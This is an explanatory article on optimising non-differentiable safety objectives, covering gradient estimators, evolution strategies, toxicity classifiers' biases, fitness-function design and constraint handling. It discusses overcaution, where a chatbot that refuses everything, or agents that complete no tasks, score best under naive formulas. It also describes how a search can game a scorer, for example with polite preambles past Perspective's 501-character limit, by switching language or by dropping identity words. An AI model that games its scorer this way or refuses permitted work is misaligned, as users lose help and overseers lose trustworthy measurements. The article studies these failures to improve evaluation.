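# Gradient-free optimisation of safety objectives that cannot be differentiated

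## What makes a safety objective impossible to differentiate

Gradient-free optimisation, or black-box search, improves a system by trying variants of it and scoring each one, without using derivatives. It is useful in AI safety because many measures of safe behaviour come from a procedure that returns only a number, such as a toxicity score for one reply or a count of broken rules over a set of test conversations. The number that a search tries to improve is called its fitness function, known as the reward in reinforcement learning and the objective in optimisation. It is a proxy for the safety aim, meaning what people want from the system, which no formula captures completely.

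Neural networks usually learn from gradients. A network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The derivative of the network's error with respect to one parameter measures how much the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass by multiplying together the derivatives of successive links in the chain. The training program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. This is very efficient, even with billions of parameters, but it needs a usable derivative at every link. If one link's derivative is zero or missing, no usable gradient reaches the parameters before it.

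### From a prompt to a count

When a language model continues the prompt "My neighbour's dog barked all night, so I", software first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. It then runs the embeddings through the model's parameters to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.30 for "called" and 0.04 for "screamed". The calculation is smooth up to this point, so a slight change to one parameter can move 0.30 to 0.3001.

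Next the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. This step has no useful derivative, because one word cannot change gradually into another, such as "called" into "screamed". For a given random draw, a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the reply exactly as it was, but occasionally swaps in a different word that alters all the words after it. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness, but the reply still changes abruptly when a different token becomes the most probable. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a paper on training several language-model agents together, states that the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens because generated text is discrete.

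The finished reply then goes to a scorer. A toxicity classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that has learned from human-labelled examples to score the toxicity of any text from 0 to 1. Perspective, a scoring service from Jigsaw and Google, calibrates this score so that users can read it as the probability that the text is toxic. A rule checker is a program that tests an output against stated conditions and reports which ones the output breaks. It always gives the same verdict for the same output. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) names symbolic verifiers and suites of unit tests (small programs that test other programs) as examples.

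Often the obstacle to differentiation is the sampling of the text, not the classifier that scores it. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) points out that most reward models are differentiable, since they are typically text classifiers built on the same transformer architecture as language models. The same is true of a downloadable toxicity classifier. Its score can be differentiated with respect to the embeddings of the input text, but no further back, because that text was sampled at random.

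A safety objective can also be impossible to differentiate because the user has no access to the scorer's internals. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, describe the usual toxicity scorer as a black box that may combine proprietary classifiers, other language models and handwritten rules. The user sends text and receives a number, but cannot get the derivatives, even though they may well exist on the provider's machines.

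The last two steps are applying a threshold and counting violations. A common convention is to treat a score of 0.5 or more as toxic; Saglam and Kalogerias cite earlier work in which this cut-off agreed with human raters 88% of the time. Replies that score 0.58 and 0.62 are both violations. The verdict changes only at the threshold, so its derivative with respect to the score is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Adding up the verdicts over a thousand prompts gives a violation count, which changes only by whole numbers.

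Rule checkers produce the same flat stretches without any classifier. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, a simulator predicts the robot's next five control steps and a checker counts the constraints the robot would violate. The safety score is that count divided by five, capped at 1, then negated. The score stays constant until the count changes, and a sixth violation does not lower it further. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses an even coarser reward for language models, which is 1 if the response is safe and does not refuse when it should help, and 0 otherwise.

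Three separate causes can make a safety objective impossible to differentiate: steps in the function, discrete sampled text, and hidden scorers. Fixing one does not fix the others. For example, averaging raw classifier scores instead of counting verdicts removes the steps, and replacing a remote scorer with a downloaded one gives access to the scorer, but the sampled text is still discrete in both cases.

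"Impossible to differentiate" is also a little too strong. Suppose that for one prompt the model gives a rude reply with probability $p$ and a polite one otherwise, and the checker returns 1 for rude and 0 for polite. Over many draws the average number of violations per reply is simply $p$, and $p$ changes smoothly with the parameters. In general, if $f(y)$ is the score of text $y$ and $p_\theta(y)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces it, the average score is

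$$\mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, f(y).$$

However jumpy $f$ is, each text has a fixed score, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The average therefore does have a derivative. What fails is the attempt to reach it by backpropagation through a sampled text, and the sum runs over far too many texts for anyone to compute it outright. (Under greedy decoding the smoothing goes away, because each prompt has only one reply.)

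### Three ways forward

Policy gradients estimate this derivative without ever differentiating the score. They belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward; the "policy" here is the language model. The method rests on an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Substituting it into the sum above gives

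$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts that the model itself produces, so sampling some replies and averaging gives an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the two factors as the direction in parameter space that makes a reply more likely and a single number for how good the reply was. That number can come from any source. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) makes the same point formally: this estimator needs only sampled values of $f$, while the alternative, which differentiates through the sample, also needs the derivative of $f$.

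The estimate is right on average but noisy, and Lambert notes that it is noisier when rewards are sparse and mostly 0 or 1. Most of the named algorithms differ in how they reduce the noise. REINFORCE, the oldest, subtracts a baseline such as the average reward, so a reply counts as good only if its reward is above the baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline and limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one reply out of four is safe and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the safe reply gets a weight of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every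 weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*SLoSa* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that has no derivative. It trains small language models to write task plans for robots, and a formal verifier sorts each plan into one of five outcomes, including success and safety violation. A successful plan earns 1, a badly formatted one earns −1, and the other failures also earn negative rewards. A non-differentiable score is therefore not enough reason by itself to give up gradients. Computing the policy gradient does not require access to the scorer's internals, but it does require the model's weights, the probabilities the model gave to its own replies, and enough memory to run backpropagation through the model.

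Another way is to replace the random draw with something smooth. The Gumbel-Softmax trick adds random noise to the model's raw token scores and turns them into a blend, say 80% "called" and 20% "went". A setting called the temperature controls how close the blend comes to a single token. The straight-through trick passes the single token forward and uses the blend's derivative on the way back. Both tricks let the classifier's gradient reach the weights through the reply, but the resulting gradient estimates are biased. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that for common discrete variables, no estimator of this kind is right on average for every differentiable score. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but can increase the noise in the gradient.

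*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared this approach with policy gradients by training a four-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. After 250 training steps, the version that combined both tricks averaged 0.763 on held-out reviews, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, and its gradients were more than fourteen times less noisy than REINFORCE's. Without the straight-through trick, the average was 0.590 and the gradients sometimes exploded. The gap in reward is hard to attribute to better gradients alone, because the winning model also moved much further from the original. Its KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, was about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. The comparison also covers only one task, and results for sentiment may not carry over to toxicity.

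This route requires the most access. The classifier must accept blends of tokens as input and share the generating model's vocabulary. Nel suggests PPO where the classifier needs real text or tokenises it differently. The score must also be differentiable, a restriction that *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) places on the whole family of methods. This excludes rule checkers, thresholded counts and remote services. One could train a differentiable imitation of any of these, but the generating model would then be trained to improve the imitation's score instead of the original's.

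Black-box search needs only a way to change something and a way to read the resulting score. Saglam and Kalogerias reduce toxicity by altering the prompt's embeddings, which requires access to those embeddings, a toxicity function and the ability to run the model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, alter the model's weights. They need access to the weights but only run the model forwards, which saves much of the memory that backpropagation uses. Someone who searches over the wording of a prompt needs only the access that an ordinary customer of a hosted model has.

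| Route | Needed from the scorer | Needed from the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | A score for each reply | Weights, reply probabilities, backpropagation | Noisy estimates |
| Differentiable substitute | Its gradient, blended tokens as input, a shared vocabulary | Backpropagation through generation | Bias, memory |
| Black-box search | A score for each candidate | Whatever the search changes, and forward runs | Many evaluations |

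The drawback in the last row is serious because each evaluation returns only one number, while backpropagation returns a derivative for every parameter. Wang and colleagues object to search that uses reward values alone for this reason. Their method applies the straight-through trick to the reply while the model is writing it, and on mathematical reasoning it needed roughly 10 to 40% fewer model calls than strong baselines. This is a good argument for using a reward gradient when one is available. Black-box search makes most sense when the model is remote, when there is too little memory for backpropagation, or when the thing to change is a prompt, a setting or a whole pipeline.

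### The basic search loop

Every black-box search proposes some candidates (variants of the system), scores each one, and then either keeps the best or averages them in proportion to their scores. The next round starts from the result. The candidates in one round are called the population.

Suppose a chatbot has a single adjustable number, $w$, and breaks a rule in 12 of 100 test conversations when $w$ is 1.0. A gradient-free search tries three values near 1.0, keeps the one with the fewest violations, and tries three more near that value.

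| Round | Values of $w$ | Violations in 100 conversations | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.1, 1.5 | 14, 11, 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 | 10, 5, 9 | 1.7 |

Two rounds have used 600 conversations and reduced the count from 12 to 5. No step required the slope of the count, which is zero almost everywhere and so could not have guided the search.

Evolution strategies (ES), the kind of search that Qiu and colleagues use, average instead of selecting. Each candidate is the current value plus random noise $\varepsilon$ times a perturbation scale $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first round above corresponds to noise of −1, 0.2 and 1. The fitness is minus the count, so that higher is better, and rescaling the three values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update multiplies each noise value by its rescaled fitness, averages the products, and moves $w$ by that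 average times a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\, \varepsilon_n.$$

The average is 0.82, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the search moves from 1.0 to about 1.41, where the second round starts. The bad candidate helped as much as the good one, because a poor score at 0.5 is evidence for moving in the opposite direction.

Qiu and colleagues apply this update to billions of weights at once, with 30 candidates per round and a $\sigma$ of 0.001. They use greedy decoding while scoring, so any difference between two candidates comes from their weights. ES gets its variety from random changes to the weights, rather than from the random choice of words as a policy gradient does. Both versions of the loop use only the count, so a value of $w$ that made the chatbot answer every question with a blank line could get the best possible score, zero.

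## Writing a fitness function from classifier scores and violation counts

A fitness function that only counts violations favours a chatbot that says nothing. Writing a better one means choosing which harm to measure, how to measure it, which prompts to run, and how to combine the results into one number. Each choice leaves something unspecified, and a search can improve its score by exploiting what is left unspecified.

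Perspective is a good case to study because researchers have used it widely and because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about such tools. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

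### Which harm is meant

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is unreasonable, disrespectful or rude and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. That suits a comment section, but for a chatbot it covers insults while missing harms such as polite instructions for making a poison or a confident answer with the wrong drug dose. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity instead and did not mention the difference. They cite a test that compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. Perspective's F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

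The definition also doesn't specify who the "someone" is. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five trained annotators the definition and the same 1,000 tweets. One annotator marked 12 tweets as toxic and another marked 103, a disagreement that a single score for everyone hides. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier to the individual reader made it 86% more accurate.

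Perspective's training labels do not quite match the definition either. Read literally, it requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone. Lowering the score therefore also removes blunt language that would not have driven anyone away.

### Which instrument measures it

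Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and this limit is undocumented. In a search over chatbot replies, a candidate that opens with a long, polite preamble could therefore score well whatever follows it.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that Perspective had scored by September 2020. When they rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Both they and Hartmann and colleagues report a net fall of 49%, but these counts give 46%.

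The updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models at different times. Rescoring their saved outputs changed the share of outputs rated toxic for 13 models and altered 24 ranks, with one OpenAI model moving from 35th to 23rd. If Jigsaw made such an update during a search, the latest candidates would appear to improve because the scoring had changed. Rescoring a fixed set of texts in every round would reveal this.

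Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Saglam and Kalogerias take it to mean "more likely toxic than not", because Jigsaw adjusts the raw scores by isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to the observed share of toxic texts. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. Both can be right, because Jigsaw's reference set was half toxic and half non-toxic, and hardly any real collection of text is. If a share $\pi$ of the texts in a collection is toxic, Bayes' rule converts a score $s$ from the balanced set into

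$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)},$$

provided that the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in the reference set. With $\pi = 0.1$, a score of 0.5 means a 10% chance of toxicity, 0.7 means 21%, and only 0.9 reaches even odds. Vidgen and colleagues found something very similar in tweets to candidates in the 2017 UK election, where a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. (The match may be partly luck, since political tweets differ from Jigsaw's data in other ways.)

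Recalibration does not change which of two replies scores higher, so a search that only compares single replies can use the raw scores. It does change averages and totals, so fifty replies with uncalibrated scores of 0.2 cannot be counted as ten toxic ones. Vidgen and colleagues recommend labelling some texts from one's own setting and refitting the curve. With 1,000 labelled tweets, this cut the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.06 on held-out tweets.

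A successful search lowers $\pi$, which makes even a good calibration inaccurate. As toxic replies become rarer, a larger share of the remaining high scores are mistakes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, asked people to rate text from models before and after several toxicity treatments. The raters found less toxicity after treatment, but after the strongest treatments they judged most of the text that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In one heavily treated model, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

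In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. Early models learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity, so they gave "I am a gay man" a high score. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles reduced the bias without hurting overall accuracy, but later studies in the 2026 review still found Perspective over-flagging LGBT content and reclaimed slurs. A search can therefore easily lower the score by dropping the word "gay".

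Switching language may be an even easier way to lower the score. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score fell from 0.132 in German to 0.012 in English, and a moderator using Perspective would have removed about four times as many tweets in German. Hartmann and colleagues cite an error in the other direction, where an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

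### What is replacing Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive will help with comparisons to older results, but it cannot support a search, which needs scores for new text.

The main alternatives are Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. Detoxify's training data come from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI's service sorts text into 13 fixed categories under a model name that always points to the latest version, so it can change without notice, as Perspective did. Guard models take a written policy as input, which lets users define the harm themselves but makes the results depend on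 the policy's wording. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Anyone running a search can at least fix the version by downloading an open model and keeping that copy.

Toxicity classifiers make well-known errors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a Detoxify model, scored African-American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high in the "identity hate" category.

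In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran several open systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The harmless test cases look like hate, as when someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the share of harmless cases flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases missed.

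| Language | Open toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 52% / 40% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The guard models are clearly better than the older classifier in English and German, barely better in Arabic, and worse in Hindi. In English, PolyGuard ranked a hateful case above a harmless one 87% of the time, against 52% for the classifier and 50% for guessing. In Hindi, PolyGuard managed 54% and the classifier 64%. These cases are hard by design, so everyday error rates are probably lower. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells moderation systems. Even so, a search that used PolyGuard to reduce hateful replies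 in English would also select against a lot of text that condemns hate.

### Which prompts to run

A fitness function measures behaviour only on the prompts it uses. RealToxicityPrompts consists of the first halves of sentences from the web, which a model has to continue. These prompts contain no requests, so they cannot show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or refuses reasonable requests. The usual procedure also stops each continuation after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues point out that this often leaves too little context for a judgement, and can cut a harmless word short, leaving a swear word.

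The prompts' dialect also affects the result. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English as prompts, their untreated model had a 72% chance of producing at least one reply in 25 tries that Perspective scored as toxic. With tweets in white-aligned English, the chance was 59%. Human raters gave the two sets of replies nearly the same average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10. Changing the mix of prompts would therefore have changed the measured toxicity much more than the toxicity people perceived.

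### How to combine the scores

Pozzobon and colleagues set out three common measures besides the plain average. All of them start from $k$ replies to each prompt, usually 25.

| Measure | Calculation | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average over all replies | Whether harm is spread out or concentrated |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts | How often the worst case happens |
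| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one reply above 0.5 | How many replies exceed 0.5, and by how much |
| Toxic fraction | Share of all replies above 0.5 | How far above 0.5 they are |

The choice of measure can change which system ranks better. Suppose two systems each answer one prompt five times. System X scores 0.45 every time, while Y scores 0.05 four times and 0.95 once. Y has the better mean, 0.23 against 0.45. X is better on the other three measures, because its highest score is lower and it never crosses 0.5.

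Using the mean score as the target can reward a search more for small changes to harmless replies than for removing toxic ones. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 replies are harmless and score 0.05, while the other ten are toxic and score 0.95. Replacing the ten toxic replies with harmless ones lowers the mean by 0.009. Changing the harmless replies so that they score 0.03 lowers it by 0.020, more than twice as much, even though nobody would notice the difference.

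The maximum avoids this but depends heavily on $k$. If each of a system's replies has a 2% chance of being toxic, the same system has a toxicity probability of about 10% with five replies and 40% with 25. Saglam and Kalogerias used three replies, so their maximum scores are not comparable with results based on 25. Taking the highest of many scores also tends to select the scorer's false positives.

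Averaging across groups of users raises the same issue. A system can do badly in one language and still have a good overall score. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as the main result, though chance alone produces a large gap when each language has few test cases.

### Counting violations

A count avoids some of these problems because each rule defines what is forbidden. The usual formula is $V = \sum_j w_j n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of times the system broke rule $j$ and $w_j$ is a weight for how serious that violation is. A plain count sets every weight to 1, which treats a rude remark and a recipe for poison as equally bad. Classifier scores cannot supply the weights because, as Welbl and colleagues note, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic.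 People therefore have to set the weights themselves, for example by deciding how many rude remarks are as bad as one poison recipe.

A fitness function that sums scores for overlapping rules gives some faults more weight than intended. Perspective returns separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, but Jigsaw never explained how they relate. A single slur can raise several of these scores and so be counted several times. Counting each bad reply once, under its most serious rule, prevents this, but a reply that breaks five rules then gets the same penalty as one that breaks only the most serious of them.

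When a violation count is turned into a rate, the result depends on the denominator. Splitting every chatbot reply into five short messages cuts violations per message by four-fifths, and adding harmless prompts to the test set lowers violations per prompt. A rate per opportunity, which divides by the number of prompts that invite a given violation, avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which prompts those are.

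Some rules, such as a list of banned words, are easy to check but measure the wrong thing. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list built from HurtLex, a published lexicon of offensive words. In English it flagged 53% of the harmless cases and missed 61% of the hateful ones, which is worse than guessing. A larger list flagged 70% of the harmless cases and missed 46% of the hateful ones. A chatbot can reach zero violations of such a rule and remain as hateful as before. Rules that require a disclaimer or a helpline number in every medical answer have the same problem, because a program can verify that the words are there but not that the advice is sound.

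### Three systems and several rankings

Suppose three chatbots receive the same 1,000 prompts, of which 20 ask for dangerous information.

- System A refuses the 20 dangerous requests but makes ten rude remarks elsewhere, which are mild violations.
- System B is always polite but gives full instructions in reply to two of the dangerous requests, which are grave violations.
- System C refuses everything.

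Suppose also that a toxicity classifier gives each rude remark 0.90, the polite instructions 0.10 and a refusal 0.02.

| Formula (lower is better) | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 10 | 2 | 0 | C, B, A |
| Highest toxicity score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | C, B, A |
| Rules broken, if each grave reply breaks six overlapping rules | 10 | 12 | 0 | C, A, B |
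| Weighted count, with a grave violation worth ten mild ones | 10 | 20 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Violations per relevant prompt (980 ordinary, 20 dangerous) | 1% | 10% | 0% | C, A, B |
| Violations per prompt answered | 1% | 0.2% | undefined | B, A |

The order of A and B depends on the formula. With the weighted count, it reverses when the weight of a grave violation passes five times that of a mild one, and the designer cannot determine by measurement which side of that threshold is right. The toxicity score puts B ahead of A because the classifier does not measure the harm that B causes. C comes first under every formula that gives it a value. C answered nothing, so its rate on the last line is zero divided by zero, and a program that records this as zero would put C first there too.

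### Adding a usefulness term

C wins because none of these formulas gives credit for helping anyone. The usual remedy is to add a term for usefulness:

$$F = U - \lambda V.$$

Here $U$ is the number of useful answers, $V$ is the weighted count of violations, and $\lambda$ is the number of useful answers the designer would give up to avoid one mild violation. Suppose A gives 800 useful answers, B gives 900 and C gives none. A grave violation again counts as ten mild ones.

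| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 800 | 0 | B, A, C |
| 20 | 600 | 500 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 100 | −200 | −1,100 | 0 | C, A, B |

B ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 10, A ranks first between 10 and 80, and C, which refuses everything, ranks first above 80. With this term, C no longer wins automatically, but the designer has to state how to weigh harm against help. Some functions leave this weighting implicit, such as Self-ReSET's all-or-nothing reward, which treats an unsafe reply and a needless refusal as equally bad. A designer can avoid $\lambda$ by capping the number of violations and maximising usefulness within that cap, but then has to choose the cap.

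Usefulness also has to be defined and measured. Penalising over-refusal (turning down requests that deserve an answer) requires someone to label which requests deserve one. "How do I kill a Python process?" is easy to label. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is harder, because an answer that keeps one reader safe could help another cause harm. Refusals are also hard to detect. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss a long, friendly reply that contains no information, and the optimiser can find such replies. Using another language model to grade usefulness catches more of them, but it raises all the earlier questions about what the grader measures, whose judgement it reflects and whether its owner will change it.

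### Who loses usefulness

An average usefulness score can stay high while a system gets much worse for a few groups of people. Two studies from 2021 showed this in models that researchers had made less toxic.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without another method, whose strength was adjustable, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English. With that method at high strength, the ratio was almost 400. Human raters also found that the detoxified models wrote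 worse continuations for prompts in African-American English and strayed from the topic more often.

Welbl and colleagues got a similar result by removing text that Perspective scored as toxic before training a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The model became worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, especially African-American English and text about Hispanic Americans. Its predictions also worsened more for text about actresses than for text about actors. Both teams attribute the damage to classifiers that associate dialects and identity words with toxicity. Neither team used black-box search, but a search guided by the same classifier would also be rewarded for avoiding such text.

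Later work shows that the bias persists in some newer tools, for some dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in Standard American English. Another, PromptGuard, over-censored 44% of harmless prompts in African-American English, 23 points more than in Standard American English. A method called SLD showed no such increase, and there was almost none for Indian English. Typing errors that altered the prompts to a similar degree did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

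These findings concern the filters themselves, so it is only an inference, although a reasonable one, that a current model tuned against them would lose as much as the 2021 models did. Adding a usefulness term may not prevent that loss. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that reward models, which developers often use to grade usefulness, are about 4% less accurate on texts in African-American English and tend to prefer white mainstream English. If such a model graded usefulness, the usefulness term would push in the same direction as the toxicity term. Measuring usefulness separately for each dialect, with raters who speak it, would at least reveal the loss.

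## Treating violations as limits instead of as part of the score

The score $F = U - \lambda V$ puts a price of $\lambda$ useful answers on each mild violation. A limit has no such exchange rate. If $x$ is a candidate, $f(x)$ its usefulness, $v(x)$ its violations and $b$ the most violations the designer will accept, the problem becomes

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(x) \le b.$$

A candidate is feasible if $v(x) \le b$. Each kind of harm can have its own limit, say ten rude remarks and no dangerous instructions, so the designer does not have to weigh one kind against another.

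Limits have drawbacks too. Reducing violations further below $b$ does not improve a candidate's score, so with $b = 10$ a search will go from two violations to ten if that raises usefulness. Yet an eleventh violation rules a candidate out, however useful it is. A penalty in the score makes sense for minor faults that people would trade for better answers, and a limit makes sense for harms that no amount of usefulness excuses.

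Suppose a search has produced four chatbots, tested each on the same 1,000 prompts, and must respect a limit of ten violations.

| Candidate | Useful answers | Violations | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 900 | 30 | No |
| L | 820 | 12 | No |
| M | 600 | 8 | Yes |
| N | 300 | 0 | Yes |

M is the right choice, because it is the most useful candidate within the limit. Several standard methods fail to choose it.

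### Fixed and adaptive penalties

The simplest method is to subtract $\lambda v$ from the usefulness and hope that the winner is feasible. With $\lambda = 2$ the winner is K, with $\lambda = 20$ it is L, and with $\lambda = 50$ it is N. No value of $\lambda$ selects M, because M beats L only if $\lambda$ is above 55 and beats N only if $\lambda$ is below 37.5. The first threshold follows because L gives 220 more useful answers than M for four more violations, and the second because M gives 300 more useful answers than N for eight more violations.

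Even where a good weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) tested fixed penalties on a standard engineering problem, the design of a cheap welded beam that stays within five limits, including limits on stress and bending. He used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. With a penalty weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations. With larger weights, all 50 runs found one, but most ended more than 50% above the lowest possible cost. The first feasible design scored so much better than the others that its copies soon filled the population.

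Language-model agents can be over-penalised in the same way. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train customer-service agents, with fixed penalties for extra tool calls and for handing the customer over to a person. On a 32-billion-parameter model, raising the first penalty from 1 to 2 and the second from 2.5 to 4 cut the share of completed tasks from 15% to 0% for an airline, from 30% to 12.5% for a retailer and from 17.5% to 2.5% for a telecoms company. The agents stayed within every limit under both settings, which is easy for an agent that completes no tasks.

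An alternative is to let the search adjust $\lambda$ as it goes. This is the Lagrangian method, and $\lambda$ is then called a multiplier. Each round ranks the candidates by $f - \lambda(v - b)$ and then updates the multiplier from the winner's violations $v^*$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(v^* - b)\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the winner is over the limit and falls while it is under.

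With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting value of $\lambda = 1$, K wins the first round with 20 violations too many, which raises $\lambda$ to 11. L then wins every round until $\lambda$ reaches 44, and each win raises $\lambda$ by 1 because L is two over the limit. At 44, N wins. N is ten under the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 39 and L wins again. From then on, the search selects L five times for every time it selects N. The average number of violations over those six rounds is exactly ten, but L breaks the limit and N gives half as many useful answers as M. A real search need not get stuck like this, because it keeps producing new candidates and the rising multiplier favours those with fewer violations. It should still keep a record of the best feasible candidate.

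The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term. *SMC-ES* (2026), which uses evolution strategies to search for control policies, gives the general form. For one limit it is

$$h = f - \lambda \tilde{c} - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\tilde{c}^{\,2}, \qquad \tilde{c} = \max\left(v - b,\ -\lambda/\rho\right),$$

with the usual clipping for a limit that may go unused. Squaring makes large excesses much more costly than small ones, and the clipping keeps the reward for staying far below the limit small. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\rho = 120$, K scores −23,900, L scores 500, M scores 607 and N scores 307. M wins, and it goes on winning as the multiplier falls to zero. With $\rho$ below 110, L would win at that point, so the method still has a number to tune.

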